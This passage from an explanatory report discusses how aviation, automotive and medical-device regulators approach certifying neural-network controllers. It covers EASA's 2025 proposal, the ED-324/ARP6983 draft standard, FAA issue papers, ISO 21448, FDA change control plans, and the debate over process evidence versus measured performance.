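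The formal proposal is Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) dates it to 10 November 2025 and describes it as detailed specifications that respond to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The act came into force in August 2024, but its requirements for high-risk systems apply to aircraft through aviation rules, which EASA still has to adapt. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026 and EASA had not published its responses by 10 September. A second proposal, to apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation, was still to come. Both proposals are part of a rulemaking task. Its terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, include enabling AI in specific aviation domains.

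Industry is writing its own standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. The work programme on EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027.

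The draft presented in 2025 covers networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards. This includes networks that copy a reference controller, including those trained with DAgger. The draft only goes up to Level C, so it would not cover a network whose failure could by itself cause a crash. ARP4754, the guideline for developing aircraft systems, allows some designs to protect against a catastrophic failure with one Level A part and an independent Level C part. The network might therefore be able to serve as the Level C part if a fallback controller is the Level A part and can recover the aircraft whenever the network fails. After a shift, the developer would have to show again that the fallback can do this for the changed plant.

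The FAA has started with individual applications instead of a general framework. It uses issue papers to settle with each applicant how a particular design will show compliance, and it expects broader standards to follow. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes learned AI, which no longer changes, from learning AI, which adapts in operation. The roadmap adds no requirements. The NASA report by Agogino and colleagues offers advice that does not bind the FAA or applicants.

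### Conditions outside the domain and changes after approval

EASA treats many changes after approval as reuse of an existing network. If an operator wants to use an approved system at another airport, for example, the developer must revise the operating domain, collect data for the new conditions and verify the network again. If only the on-board computer changes, most of the evidence about data remains valid, but the developer must repeat the verification on the new hardware. A heavier version of an aircraft would presumably require the same steps as a new airport. Gradual wear, such as a softening spring, does not prompt an application for approval, so only monitoring or maintenance limits can catch it.

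For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken but a function was inadequate for the situation. It divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers make the known hazardous scenarios safe and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. This approach suits a copied controller, which can fail when the plant changes even if no part is broken. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for AI in vehicles, including how to define the input space, manage data and keep the safety argument valid during operation. Under both documents, manufacturers should monitor vehicles in the field and respond to what they find. Both are voluntary unless a regulation or contract requires them.

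American medical device law lets a manufacturer get some changes to a device approved in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A 2022 amendment gave the FDA the power to authorise these plans, but the agency's guidance on how to write them is not binding.

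The maker of an insulin pump might plan to retrain its network on more patients and release a new version only if every dose stays within a fixed amount of the original algorithm's dose. FDA guidance also allows for changes that software makes automatically, which EASA does not accept yet. But such a plan covers changes to the device. It does not cover a change in the plant while the approved network stays the same, as when a patient falls ill and responds differently to insulin.

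### Process evidence or measured performance

DO-178C relies mostly on process evidence because, as Butler and Finelli argued, testing cannot demonstrate failure rates as low as one in a billion hours. An authority can still require that competent people follow a careful method. EASA extends this reasoning to neural networks, saying that their behaviour cannot be separated from the data and training that produced them. A measured error rate means little without a record of where the test cases came from and whether the developers had used them before.

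Supporters of measured performance reply that an authority can learn less from a careful process about a network than about a program, since people did not write the network's weights and cannot review them one by one. The uniform sampling that Schwan and colleagues used to train their converter network might well have passed a process audit, but the network's large error near one corner showed up only in a calculation on the finished network. SAE International and EUROCAE lean toward this view when they describe their draft as performance-based and equate safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds, though the draft also contains process objectives that grow stricter with the consequences of failure.

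The case for measurement is stronger when a network copies a reference controller, because developers can compare the two on millions of cases or, for small networks, calculate the worst error. An authority that has such a bound has little reason to care how the developers tuned the training. But measuring agreement cannot show whether the reference was safe, or whether 1.2 was the right growth factor to test. People have to determine that by reviewing the operating domain, weighing the load, or measuring the plant, and the authority has to judge how well they did it. EASA has commissioned research because practical methods for several of its objectives do not exist yet, as it acknowledges in a report from that project.
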